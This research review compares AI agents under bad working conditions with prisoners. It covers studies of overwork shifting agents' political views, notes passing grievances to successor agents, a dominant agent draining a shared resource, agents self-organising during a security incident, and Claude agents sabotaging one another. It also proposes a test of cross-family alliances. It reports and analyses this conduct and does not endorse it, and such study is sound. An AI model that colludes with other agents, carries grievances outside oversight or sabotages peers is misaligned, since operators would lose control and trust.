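Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested whether bad working conditions change the opinions that agents express. They described the results in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published by a research lab that Hall, a Stanford political economist, started. Across 3,680 sessions, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document. They varied four things:

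- **Work.** The manager either accepted the summary quickly or rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong.
- **Pay.** The four workers received equal credits, or unequal credits based on performance, on a coin flip or on a rule that favored a human-operated system.
- **Tone.** The manager was respectful or curt.
- **Stakes.** Some agents learned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

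Each agent then filled in a political survey. Repeated rejection made all three models somewhat more likely to question the system's legitimacy. The shift was only 2 to 5 percent of the seven-point scale, though for Claude it was 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the usual standards. Only Claude also became more favorable to unions and redistribution, and to the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. Unequal pay and a curt manager made little difference.

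Pointless rejection mattered more than pay, which resembles prisoners' common complaints about arbitrary rules. But endorsing unions in a survey doesn't show that an agent would join one. The study didn't test whether the four workers would act together, and it couldn't show whether they would have included agents from other families.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a note for a future version of themselves, then gave the notes to new agents doing the easier work. New agents that received notes from agents that had done the grinding work expressed more critical views on average, even though the notes rarely mentioned politics. Free Systems calls this result preliminary.

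In one note, Gemini warned its successor about arbitrary rules and advised it to look for ways to be heard and, if there were none, to "simply execute the task as given". At Attica, transferred prisoners brought news of a broken promise, which helped other men decide whether to trust the state. Gemini also passed on a grievance, but its advice was closer to Sykes and Messinger's rule about bearing hardship without complaint than to a call for a strike.

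There is good reason to doubt that the agents meant any of this. Language models learn from human writing, including complaints about bosses and capitalism. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that thankless tasks may lead an agent to draw on such writing and take on the persona of a disgruntled Reddit user. The survey's questions about unions and inequality may have helped encourage this persona. Some agents also showed signs of knowing they were in a study.

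Role-play could still matter if an agent acts on the role, but the study measured only what agents said. Hall acknowledged that he and his colleagues still had to connect these attitudes to behavior. A fair test might measure whether overworked agents do worse on a later task, or pass up points to support another agent's complaint.

### The missing test of shared hardship

No known experiment puts agents from several model families under a common hardship and measures whom they side with. The closest ones either use agents that all run on the same model or don't measure alliances.

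Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, placed three subordinate agents under a dominant one, with all four drawing on a shared resource that grew back each round. Groups of equal GPT-5 agents always preserved the resource for the full 12 rounds, but GPT-5 groups never did when one agent could take everything the others left. GPT-4o groups still preserved it under that arrangement. The subordinates couldn't see one another's choices before acting and had no way to remove the dominant agent, so the game couldn't test revolt.

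Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, simulated conditions closer to confinement. An automated system running a shared residence made increasingly coercive demands on five agents, finally telling them to choose someone to expel into freezing weather. All five were Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing human characters. Fukui measured how far they withdrew into private monologue and how often they used certain kinds of words. They withdrew more when a hidden coordinator edited their messages than when they had a visible leader. Withdrawal is one response to hardship, but measuring it reveals little about whether the agents supported one another.

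*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) compares hidden with visible censorship in 262 simulations of four commercial models. It looks for disturbed behavior in the group as a whole and doesn't test whether different model families would form alliances.

It wouldn't be hard to test directly how much family labels divide agents under the same restriction. Researchers could put agents from several model families in mixed groups and show family names in only half of the groups. They could then let each agent choose between relief for its own family and a smaller chance of relief for everyone, and compare the choices made with and without names.

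Until someone runs such a test, any answer must be inferred from separate studies. Mixed groups that can see family names would probably divide by family to some extent, though perhaps not much if all the agents were the newest models. There is less reason to expect them to unite as AIs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents stopped favoring their own group when they believed the other group was human, although doubt about that could bring the favoritism back. In the conformity experiment, models gave only slightly more weight to an AI majority, and most of that difference disappeared when the models used reasoning.

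### How far the prison comparison holds

The comparison works best for visible markers. Agents divided by whatever label the researchers showed them, even a color, and prisoners in California divide by categories that officials record at intake. But hiding family names should work better among agents than dropping official racial labels would in prison, because a researcher can remove an agent's label by deleting a line of text, while prisoners can still see each other's race.

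Reputation also seems to matter in similar ways among prisoners and AI agents. Skarbek argues that prisoners rely on groups when they can't know everyone's record. In Chen's experiment, the stronger models followed an individual's record over the group's, giving more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. Agents with reliable records of one another might therefore have little use for family labels, even in a population of 5,000, since software can store far more reputations than a prisoner can remember. This inference assumes that someone keeps the records and lets the agents see them.

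Communication lets agents act together, but it doesn't determine who joins. According to Del Giudice and colleagues, about 700 of some 1,200 agents organized themselves on a shared message board during a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which attributed the agents' participation partly to "a general inclination to help their peers". The incident is much better evidence of spontaneous cooperation than any survey. But the agents weren't protesting a shared hardship, and the mixed groups studied by Del Giudice and colleagues split into factions even though they could also communicate.

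**Individual exit** is harder to compare between prisoners and agents. At Pelican Bay, a man could leave isolation by informing on others. Chen's agents could give up points to change groups, and many did. An agent at work usually has no such option, but it may not want one. When its session ends, it doesn't go home or serve another year, and the operator can start a new copy. Closing off an agent's exit won't necessarily affect it as it did the prisoners in the BBC study, who had wanted to be guards.

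The comparison is weakest on trade. Prison gangs guarantee debts and protect drug income. Most agents own nothing once a task is over, so they have no debts for a group to guarantee. This could change if companies let agents keep budgets or computing time for long periods and trade with strangers. Governance theory would then predict some institution to enforce deals, but the companies could provide it themselves, as well-run prisons do.

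Two AI agents can be copies of the same model, which makes them far more alike than any two members of a prison gang. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that telling models how similar their decisions are to another agent's can lead them to cooperate, though models differ drastically in how they respond. A copy might join a protest without a promise from the other copies, reasoning that they will decide as it does. The models also tended to judge themselves highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning. If that happens between model families, a sense of similarity could also unite agents from different families. Nobody has tested either possibility under hardship.

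Agents also work toward goals that others assign them, so two copies of Claude may have opposite instructions, whereas prisoners of every race want better food and an earlier release. Cassel and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which groups of Claude agents sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted, even though they were the same model.

An operator can edit or erase an agent's memory as well. Prisoners remembered for years which promises officials had broken and which men had informed on others. An agent may remember neither unless it has a stored record, like the notes in the overwork study. Its grievances could disappear suddenly, or spread to thousands of new agents that never experienced the original treatment.

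The most basic difference between prisoners and AI agents is that nobody knows whether the agents have interests. Sykes's account of prison society begins with men who suffer and look for relief. Cassel and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether language models could be conscious or have welfare. If they have no welfare, an agent can produce a convincing complaint and still have nothing to gain from a successful revolt.
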